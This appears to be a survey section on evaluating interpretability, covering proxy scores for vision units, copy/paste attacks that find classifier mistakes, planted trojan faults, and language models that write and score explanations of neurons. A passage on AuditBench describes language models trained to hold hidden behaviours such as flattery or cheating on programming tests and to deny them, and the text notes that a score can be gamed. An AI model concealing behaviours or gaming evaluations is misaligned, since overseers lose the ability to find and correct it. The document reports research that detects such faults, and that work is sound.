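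The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units were about equally clear in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the worst ones. In the models with the most variation, a separate cluster of units scored only slightly above 0.5, so their examples gave DreamSim almost no useful information. Comparing average scores would hide these units, which most need another kind of explanation.

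The human raters in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* had scored too few features to show whether gated SAEs were easier to interpret than ordinary ones. On one layer of GoogLeNet, MIS showed no systematic difference between the two, and neither was much better than the layer's own units, which already averaged 0.91. On a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.85, features from ordinary SAEs averaged up to 0.92. SAEs may therefore help most where the original units are hard to understand.

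More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The 2023 study had found no such pattern with photographs, but it compared only nine models and could easily have missed a correlation of that size. A ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern during training. Its score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, then replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

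Another possible explanation is that DreamSim misses abstract patterns that people can see, and therefore underrates the models that rely on them most. This is hard to rule out because only nine of the 835 models have human scores.

### Ruling out the wrong image

A later experiment showed that participants in the human test can choose correctly without understanding what activates the unit, by recognising that one of the new images resembles the weak examples. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give little information about what activates it. Participants should then have had to guess, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

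In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher when the baselines are taken into account.

MIS has the same weakness, because its formula gives the weak examples as much influence as the strong ones. In the stripes example, the strong examples contribute 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23 to the gap and the weak ones contribute 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the strong examples contributed nothing, the unit would still score σ(0.10 / 0.16), or 0.65. The high correlation with people may therefore partly reflect a shortcut that the program and the participants share.

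Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that have no wrong image for participants to rule out. In one, participants see examples of an SAE feature and click where they think it is active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in a few words. Language and image-text models then score how well the descriptions match the examples and each other. The researchers tested six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

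All four general-purpose models, including CLIP and SigLIP, did worse than a model of the same size trained to recognise labelled categories. On the clicking task, the labelled-category model scored 86 out of 100 and the others scored between 71 and 80, where 50 is chance. People were most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions. Asking people how clear a feature seems is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on it.

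The paper concludes that interpretability and performance are unrelated, but six models are too few to show that. The correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, almost the same as the correlation between MIS and accuracy across 835 models. The new correlation was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to reject the earlier MIS result.

This study also cost only roughly $1,300 before any fees, with about 440 people paid $2.95 each to cover around 6,000 features. A pilot had shown that a model's average depends more on how many features people see than on how many people see each feature. Researchers who only want to compare a few models may not need a proxy. But one or two answers per feature are too few to show which features are hard to understand, and MIS can score every unit separately.

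### Measures of clarity and mixed meanings

A low MIS doesn't show why a unit is hard to understand. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, offer several measures that separate possible reasons. SemanticLens collects the images that most strongly activate a neuron, crops them to the relevant part and uses a model such as CLIP to turn each crop into an embedding. It then calculates:

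- **Clarity:** the average cosine similarity between all pairs of embeddings for one neuron.
- **Polysemanticity:** whether the neuron responds to several different things. The program splits the embeddings into two clusters, adds up each cluster and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two totals from 1.
- **Similarity:** the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two neurons.
- **Redundancy:** each neuron's similarity to its closest match, averaged over a group of neurons.

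Suppose a neuron has 30 examples, 15 of cats and 15 of cars. If the similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 between them, clarity is 0.54 and polysemanticity is 0.63. Another neuron might have 30 loosely related examples, with a similarity of 0.54 between every pair. Its clarity is also 0.54, but its polysemanticity is only 0.05. The first neuron probably needs two explanations, while the second may need one broad explanation or better examples.

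In user studies with more than 218 people, the measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity all correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. The measures were often better than the participants at picking the odd one out of three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues point out that paid online workers have a reason to hurry, so people who took more care might have done better.

Dreyer and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained longer and to higher accuracy had clearer neurons than the standard version, which seems to contradict the MIS results. They looked only at the layer before the output, where longer training had produced neurons specific to one category, such as a neuron for the fur of a certain dog breed. MIS is averaged over nearly all layers, so both results could be right.

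SemanticLens can also help people decide which neurons to inspect. In one case, the researchers listed concepts that a network should use to recognise an ox, such as horns, and some that it should not use. The program compared each neuron's average embedding with the embedding of each concept. People then looked at important neurons that matched nothing on the list and found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen.

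A second case shows the limits of this approach. In a network that detects skin cancer, the researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer because they matched irrelevant features such as plasters, rulers and reddened skin. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but adding a red tint still cut accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%. The remaining neurons evidently carried information about redness, even though the researchers had not chosen to remove them based on their strongest examples. Retraining the network with artificial versions of these features worked much better.

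### Beyond the strongest activations

MIS has a similar limitation. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their images from the ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million, so 200 strong images are roughly the top one in 6,400. People understand much less about a unit's weaker activations. When the 2023 study repeated the human test on two models with new images from the 99th percentile of activation, which is still high, accuracy fell sharply. Units that people had understood well in the easy test were not necessarily well understood in the harder one. Researchers can also calculate MIS with less extreme images, but the comparisons with people used the extreme ones.

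The score also doesn't explain what a unit does. Even if a unit scores 0.95, a person or an automated method still has to describe what it responds to and check whether the description is faithful. MIS saves time only on choosing what to inspect, by showing which units are likely to be worth studying through their examples and which need a different method.

A high score also doesn't mean that a unit does anything useful. An untrained network scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. This could become a serious problem if developers trained networks to raise the score, which Zimmermann and colleagues suggest as a future use. The easiest way to raise it might be to make each unit's top 200 images share an obvious colour, whatever the unit does on the other million images. The researchers warn that a network trained for the score could do very well while people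 still couldn't understand how it makes decisions. The 0.80 correlation comes from networks that nobody had trained to score well, so developers who trained for the score would need to test the new units on people again.

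## Automated search for a classifier's mistakes, with people screening the results

Developers often want to understand a network so that they can predict its mistakes. Its accuracy on test photographs only partly predicts them, because the test set may not contain the combinations of objects that cause them. A classifier that recognises bees well might still fail when a traffic light is beside the bee, and few test sets include such a photograph.

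Researchers can find these combinations by pasting part of one photograph into another and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. This is called a copy/paste attack. If one kind of object keeps pushing the answer towards the same wrong category, the network has probably learned to associate the two. In early examples, people had to guess what to paste. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced a way to automate this step. The survey that proposed screening cites the method as an example of using a model trained on human-labelled data to reduce the work people do.

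### Guessing what to paste

The manual version started from artificial images. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted an image generator until the small patches it made caused a classifier to label bees as flies. The patches showed coloured circles. A person then had to study them, think of a real object that looked similar and try photographs of it. Photographs of traffic lights worked, and in one case the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

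The second step matters because an artificial patch may work for a reason that people can't see, such as a fine pattern hidden in the circles. Using an ordinary photograph of a traffic light tests the explanation that people can see. But the researchers tried only about ten photographs for most of these attacks, and reported results for the 6 source images out of 50 on which each attack worked best, so the examples show that such mistakes exist but not how common they are.

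### How SNAFUE works

The automated method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell applied it to ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet. Suppose the aim is to find out what makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton:

1. Use an image generator to make 30 patches that push pictures of envelopes towards "carton", and keep the ten that work best.
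2. Run the ten patches through the network and record the activations in the layer just before the output. Each list of activations is the patch's embedding.
3. Do the same for 265,457 ordinary images. The program can reuse these embeddings for every other pair of categories.
4. Find the 300 ordinary images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any patch. Leave out images for which the network ranks "carton" among its ten most likely answers, since a picture of a carton would reveal little.
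5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of envelopes at random positions. Keep the ten that most increase the network's confidence in "carton".
6. Show the ten images to a person, who describes what they have in common.

For envelopes and cartons, the answer was cats.

Before comparing embeddings, the program gives less weight to activations that differ a lot between the patches. If activation *j* has an average of μ and a standard deviation of *s* across the ten patches, its weight is

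$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{s_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

An activation with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets a weight of zero. The comparison therefore depends mostly on what the patches share. The paper describes a second weight that favours the more effective patches, but this weight multiplies a patch's whole embedding by one number. That doesn't change a cosine similarity, so as written the second weight can at most remove the weakest patch.

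Comparing embeddings saves a lot of computing. Pasting every ordinary image into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of categories, whereas step 5 takes 15,000. Making the artificial patches takes most of the remaining computing. Casper and colleagues found that the results were about as good with 4 patches as with 64, probably because the patches resembled each other. Using fewer patches saves computing, but the finding also suggests that the patches may all reveal the same weakness and miss others.

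### Where the human labels come in

Nobody labels anything during the search, and the 265,457 ordinary images don't need labels. The program relies instead on the labels people gave ImageNet's photographs when sorting them into categories. It uses these labels to check which photographs show envelopes, so it can identify wrong answers. The labels also shaped the embeddings, since a network that has learned to sort photographs by their contents tends to give similar embeddings to images with similar contents. This lets the program find resemblances that a person would otherwise have to notice, such as the one between coloured circles and traffic lights.

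The comparison uses the network's own embeddings because the aim is to find images that this particular network treats as similar, even if a person would see no resemblance. The embeddings measure this more directly than DreamSim, which predicts how similar two images look to people. Mistakes in the comparison do limited harm because step 5 tests every image that gets through, but that test can't recover images that the comparison wrongly leaves out.

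The filter in step 4 is less reliable because it uses the network to check whether an image looks like the target category, and the network's classifications are what the researchers are investigating. In a search for images that make the network misclassify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, the filter let through pictures of African elephants, which a person would have rejected at once.

### What the search found

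Casper and colleagues searched earlier papers for every successful copy/paste attack on an ImageNet classifier and found nine. Without human involvement, SNAFUE found ordinary images that worked for all nine pairs of categories. In most cases, these images were similar in content to the ones people had chosen, and some showed features that the earlier papers had missed. Three of the nine were easier targets because the original attack only had to work on a single photograph.

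They then ran a much larger search, pairing each of the 1,000 categories with the five that the network most often confused with it. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 pasted images, of which 6.9% produced the intended mistake at least half the time. For comparison, the researchers pasted in pieces of photographs that did show the target category, and 10.4% of those succeeded. SNAFUE's success rate was about two-thirds of that, even though most of its images showed something else. The program chose and scored its images on the same 50 photographs, which probably raised the figures somewhat, but the comparison images went through the same selection.

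Some of the mistakes seem to come from the training photographs. Pictures of young children made the network label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle, presumably because children often appear with tricycles. Others are harder to explain. The network associated black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs.

Unrelated categories were much harder to confuse. Casper and colleagues wanted to know what might stop a car's vision system from noticing a pedestrian, so they tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, such as a fire engine or a street sign. Only one of the 1,000 pasted images worked on at least half the photographs. For 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one image worked at least once, but that standard is easy to meet with ten images and 50 photographs per pair. The artificial patches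 usually worked, so the network had weaknesses that SNAFUE could not reproduce with ordinary images.

### What people still had to interpret

The ten images are easy to describe when they all show cats. In a search involving two breeds of brown dog, the images included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was unclear which mattered. Other sets had nothing obvious in common.

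Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too. One model captioned each image, and an early version of ChatGPT summarised the captions. The summaries correctly described the sets of cats and children, but they described the black and white birds only as birds, missed the colour of the red cars and gave no common theme for the parallel lines. The test covered only five sets, and current models would probably do better.

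A good description also needs to be tested. SNAFUE shows only that ten particular pictures of cats cause a mistake. Cats in general might not, because the pictures might share a texture or a background that matters more. Someone could check this by pasting in new pictures of cats, much as the earlier researchers did with traffic lights, but SNAFUE doesn't include this step.

The reading time is manageable for a search of this size. In 963 of the 5,000 pairs, the best image worked at least half the time. If each set takes 0.8 minutes to read, the same as checking an explanation, reading the sets for those pairs would take 13 hours. But ImageNet has almost a million ordered pairs of categories, and reading a set for each would take more than 13,000 hours, so the saving depends on choosing the right pairs to search.

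### Twelve planted faults

None of this shows how many faults the search missed, because nobody knows how many the network has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting faults, known as trojans, themselves. They altered a small share of ImageNet's images or labels and trained a ResNet-50 a little further on the altered data, so that certain triggers would produce a chosen wrong answer.

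| Type of trigger | Faults | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small added picture | 4 | A smiley makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A change of style | 4 | A jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object in the photograph | 4 | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers compared nine tools, including SNAFUE and the 2021 method, that create or search for images linked to a given answer. Each tool produced ten images per fault, and participants used them to choose the trigger from eight options. One hundred people took the test for each tool, and another hundred saw the output of all nine, for a total of 1,000.

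With the best single tool, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, people recognised it about 42% of the time. SNAFUE, the 2021 method and a new variant of that method were among the best tools. No tool reliably revealed the changes of style. Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the highest average, but the gain was not statistically significant, and people had 90 images per question instead of ten.

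Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP, which did worse than people. They tried 16 tools of a different kind, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even when given images that contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled to do better than a simple program that marks edges.

The test measures screening quite directly, since people only had to recognise a trigger from machine-made images. It was easier than real debugging in some ways, because the researchers told each tool which wrong answer to investigate and people chose from a short list that always included the correct trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that a useless image may resemble the correct option most by chance. They suspect this happened with one tool whose images were essentially noise.

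In a separate experiment, the researchers measured what SNAFUE misses by adding the four small trigger pictures to its collection of ordinary images, so that it only had to pick them out. SNAFUE put the right picture in its top ten for two of the four faults.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then offered others $4,000 for beating the 49% record and $1,000 for each of four further faults whose triggers they had kept secret (MIT CSAIL, *Challenges and Prizes*). *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches. Changes of style remained very hard to identify.

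Each team had one guess per secret fault. The column headings give the wrong answer, with the true trigger in brackets:

| Method | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
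| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

SNAFUE came last, but two of its wrong guesses may well be real weaknesses that the network had before anyone planted a fault, since barrels look like drums and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. If so, SNAFUE got no credit for finding them.

The two methods that found all four triggers both compared the faulty network with one that had no planted faults, a comparison developers could not normally make. TextCAVs, for example, uses CLIP to estimate how much each concept in a long list affects an answer, then ranks the concepts by how much more they affect the faulty network than the other one. If a fault arises naturally in training, developers have no clean copy to compare with, and another network trained on the same photographs may well have the same fault.

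### Does success on planted faults carry over?

Planted faults are useful for comparing tools because researchers know what each tool should find. A tool that can't find an obvious one probably needs more work, and Casper and colleagues call this test "a basic sanity check". But training tends to create an unusually strong link between a planted trigger and the classifier's answer, so natural faults may be harder to find.

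Many other groups have used planted faults. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists several competitions, including a series of 27 tasks that the US standards agency NIST ran between 2020 and 2024, and describes a new one for time-series forecasting models. The best evidence on whether results carry over comes from a benchmark that planted the same faults in more than one way.

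In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

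Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that look inside the model, such as sparse autoencoders, helped with only one of the four groups:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change from tools that look inside |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
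| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A researcher who had tested only the first group would have recommended tools that made things worse elsewhere. If results don't carry over between two ways of planting the same behaviour, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent did not always act on good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. People who screen a tool's output could also fail to follow up on useful evidence.

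### Looking for faults nobody planted

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 130 image models they had built with known dependencies, then used it on ordinary models. One of the 130 was a bird detector that gives its full score only if the image includes a beach. The agent proposes a feature that the model might depend on, then generates images with and without that feature to see whether the score changes as expected. If it doesn't, the agent tries again.

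The agent then examined two widely used models. It found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The generated images supported both findings. But the tests with planted faults give a reason to doubt that these findings are complete. When a model needed two conditions at once, the agent found both 80% of the time. When either condition was enough, it found both only 20% of the time, probably because it stopped after the first. Li and colleagues tested only five models of each kind, but the agent could easily miss a second condition in YOLOv8 without anyone knowing.

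Checking the mistakes that a search does find is much easier, because a person can look at the image. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looks for objects that image-and-language models wrongly report in images. Like SNAFUE, it generates artificial images that cause the mistake, then finds similar real images and tests them. It searches billions of web images, and when one causes the mistake, it also tests similar images to make sure the mistake is not a one-off.

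For three models and 380 kinds of object, DASH found more than 950,000 images, in over 19,000 groups, where a model reported an object that was not there. One model reported leopards in pictures of beads, and another reported dams in cartoons of frogs. An object detector, rather than a person, checked that the object was absent, with a strict setting that rejected any image in which it might be present.

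Augustin and colleagues then checked ten images per object for one of the models, or 3,800 in total, which is a small amount of human work for a collection of this size. The object was present in 5.2% of the images, and the answer was debatable in 7.8%. They also checked an older, human-labelled test, looking only at images where the model's "yes" contradicted the label, and found the object in 25.5% of them. The comparison makes the human labels look a little worse than they should, because the model made few mistakes on that test, so label errors made up a larger share of the disagreements.

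Training the model on some of the images DASH found raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 68.0% on a new test made from other DASH images, which two people had checked. On three tests that other groups built, its accuracy changed by +2.2, +0.3 and −0.8 percentage points. The training clearly helped with the kind of mistake DASH finds, but there is much less evidence that it helped with mistakes DASH would miss.

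## Language models that write and score explanations

SNAFUE can find ten images that cause a mistake, but a person still has to describe what they have in common. Language models can write such descriptions. An explainer model reads examples that activate a unit and writes an explanation, and a scorer model tests how well that explanation predicts the unit's activations. The score is a proxy for human judgment of whether the explanation is faithful.

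### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model:

1. Show GPT-4 passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short explanation.
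2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some other passages without their activations. Ask it to simulate the neuron by predicting its activation at every token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If *a*ₜ is the real activation at token *t*, *s*ₜ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all the tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

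It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Here is an example with five tokens and two competing explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction from "mathematical terms" | Prediction from "words about school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| algebra | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| exam | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
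| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.48** |

For the first explanation, the top of the fraction is 60 and the two sums below it are 48 and 80, so the score is 60 / √3,840, or 0.97. The second explanation puts the highest activation on the wrong word and scores half as much. Doubling every prediction would not change either score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the model. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

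A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the simulation may have applied a good explanation badly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could describe a mere correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. It could also miss the neuron's function. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

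In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested for both weaknesses. They checked whether neurons were active on all the text that fitted the explanation and on no other text, and whether changing a neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

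### Why yes-or-no questions are cheaper

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer predicts a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler questions. In detection, the scorer reads an explanation and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer classifies them as fitting the explanation or not. In passages that activate the feature, the marked tokens are the ones where it is active, while in other passages they are tokens where it is not.

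The table gives their estimates for scoring features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 passages for each feature:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 |

The faster simulation method needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models did not offer, so users of those models had to pay for the slower method.

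Yes-or-no questions lose little information about SAE features, because most of what there is to know about such a feature is when it is active. The saving also lets researchers test more passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature was inactive and 100 where it was active, with the active ones spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest. Researchers usually run simulations on only a few passages, chosen largely from those with the strongest activations.

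The two questions reveal different errors. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, and the explainer writes "the word bank". This explanation does well on fuzzing, because the marked word in every active passage is "bank". It does worse on detection if some inactive passages use "bank" in the financial sense, since the scorer will wrongly accept them. An explanation such as "text about rivers" identifies the right passages but not the right word.

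At these prices, scoring all 16,384 features of a small SAE by fuzzing would cost about $110, whereas one person would need about 218 hours to read the explanations. Scoring explanations still costs much more than writing them, at about $6,800 per million compared with about $200.

Neither question suits features whose main role is to change the output. For these, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the explanation given the altered text than given normal text. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so a low fuzzing score sometimes means that the explainer described what activates the feature instead of how the feature changes the output.

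### Explainers that learn from people, experiments or predictions

The explainer in these methods is a general-purpose language model that nobody trained for the job. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, learned from descriptions that people had written of parts of images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, explain that it looks for the description *d* with the highest pointwise mutual information with *E*, the image regions where a neuron is active:

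$$\log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d)$$

The second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything. If "an object" has a probability of 0.2 both for these regions and for images in general, it scores 0. If "the ears of a dog" has a probability of 0.05 for these regions and 0.001 in general, it scores log 50, or 3.9. CLIP-Dissect uses a similar formula but can only choose from a fixed list, while MILAN can compose new phrases. MILAN needs no further human work once trained, but it will presumably do worse on images unlike those that people described.

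An explainer that only reads examples can't check its guess. MAIA (2024) is an agent that runs repeated experiments on a vision neuron before it settles on an explanation. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent to explain SAE features in language models. Experiments can separate explanations that fit the original examples equally well. For instance, an agent could test whether the algebra neuron also activates on "geometry" and on "homework". But experiments require more computation for each unit and may not produce better explanations. On circuits, Haklay and colleagues' agent did no better than a system that read a fixed set of results once.

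Predictive Concept Decoders, from the research organisation Transluce, need no human-written explanations for training. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay by one of their developers, describes an encoder that compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder that must predict the model's output from this list alone. Training data is plentiful because running the model on any web page produces both the activations and the output. The developers then train the system further to answer users' questions about the model.

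The decoder gets all its information about the activations from the list of concepts, so people can read the list to see what an answer was based on. But training selects concepts that help the decoder, whether or not they make sense to people. Someone may still have to work out what a concept means, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. People can at least test many of the answers, for instance by checking whether the model behaves as the system predicted.

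### How closely scorers match people

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The correlation between each method's scores and the average human rating was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fuzzing and detection are worse than simulation, which needs more compute. A method that needs even less compute, comparing embeddings of the explanation and the passage, reached only 0.32.

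Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explanation from the test. The rater sees five short passages. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. If the feature has a clear meaning, the rater should be able to pick out the intruder without putting that meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose did this themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

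Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with the human raters' accuracy, but was usually lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human raters' results had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's results had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with those of the two raters. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five tests per feature. The raters were also interpretability researchers, and other people might find different features clear.

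The paper also tried a text version of Zimmermann and colleagues' image method, using a small model to compare embeddings of the examples. Its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.48. One likely reason is that it compares whole passages, while a feature is often active on a single word.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, October 2026) compared a scorer with people on sub-networks, a kind of unit that is harder to explain. Some language models contain groups of these sub-networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One sub-network handled both code in the C programming language and herbs and spices, although many researchers had expected each to specialise in one subject. An explanation therefore has to list many unrelated patterns.

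Two people and the scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, each judged whether 150 passages matched the explanations of 25 sub-networks. The people agreed with each other on 81% of passages and with the scorer on 86%. Much of this agreement would happen by chance, because most of the answers were the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If raters agree on a share *p* of items and chance would produce a share *c*, then

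$$\kappa = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

For the two people, *c* was about 0.62, so κ = (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.49. Between people and the scorer, κ was 0.60. The difference was not statistically significant, and all the passages came from one layer of one model, but the result suggests that the scorer applies an explanation about as consistently as a second person would.

The people and the scorer could agree perfectly about what an explanation means even if the explanation was wrong. In the main experiment on the same model, fewer than half of the passages the scorer accepted had gone to the sub-network in question, and the scorer missed about a third of the passages that had.

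There is less evidence for images. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to vision SAEs. They divided each image into 16 squares, had one model caption each square, and gave the captions to Gemma, a language model. People did a similar task with the images themselves. They looked at five examples, described the concept, and predicted how active the feature was in each square of ten other images.

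The study began with 21 participants and kept 16 whose descriptions were specific enough. It covered only two features, one for branches and one for water, which took each person 25 minutes on average. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Images that were hard for Gemma tended to be hard for people, but two features are too few to show whether Gemma and people would find the same features clear or unclear. Gemma also scored higher than the average person on both features, so even a reliable score of this kind might overstate how well people understand a feature.

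### Explanations that people approve but cannot use

In all of these studies, people rated explanations or repeated the scorer's task. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) also tested whether explanations helped people with a different task. The researchers trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. To learn how its behaviour changed during training, they ran the game transcripts through a second model with an SAE and looked for features that became more or less active over time.

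A language model explained the features and combined related ones into broader hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly talked like an emperor. For comparison, language models produced another set of hypotheses by summarising the transcripts without an SAE.

Three developers of the game environment, none of them interpretability researchers, judged 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They said whether each one was worth exploring and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped with a practical task. A language model or a person saw two excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was later, with and without a hypothesis.

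| Source of hypotheses | Experts: worth exploring | Experts: easy to apply | Clearly helped the language model | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The experts liked the summaries most and would have kept most of them if they had screened the hypotheses by reading them, but the summaries helped least. The language model was also a poor guide to what would help people, since nearly all the grouped hypotheses improved its accuracy but only just over half improved people's. The best grouped hypothesis raised people's accuracy by 52 percentage points. One about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, apparently because people looked for foreign words even though several of the excerpts contained none.

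The test with people had 32 participants and 277 responses, about 15 per hypothesis, so the figure for any one hypothesis is uncertain. The short excerpts also put the summaries at a disadvantage, since the summaries often described strategies that develop over a whole game. The language model had an easier task because its excerpts were chosen so that one of them usually showed the behaviour.

An explanation can also score well but be too long to help people. Lasy and colleagues found that using 45 features instead of 25 to explain each sub-network improved the score by about 0.03 but made the explanation about 90 tokens longer. A language model can read the longer text with almost no extra computation, but a person may stop paying attention. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for length.

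### Scoring well without reading the explanation

If a program can get a high score without reading the explanation, the score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such programs in December 2026. Researchers use fuzzing scores to compare SAEs and explainers, and tools such as DECODE use scores of this kind, so a flaw in the scores could affect many results.

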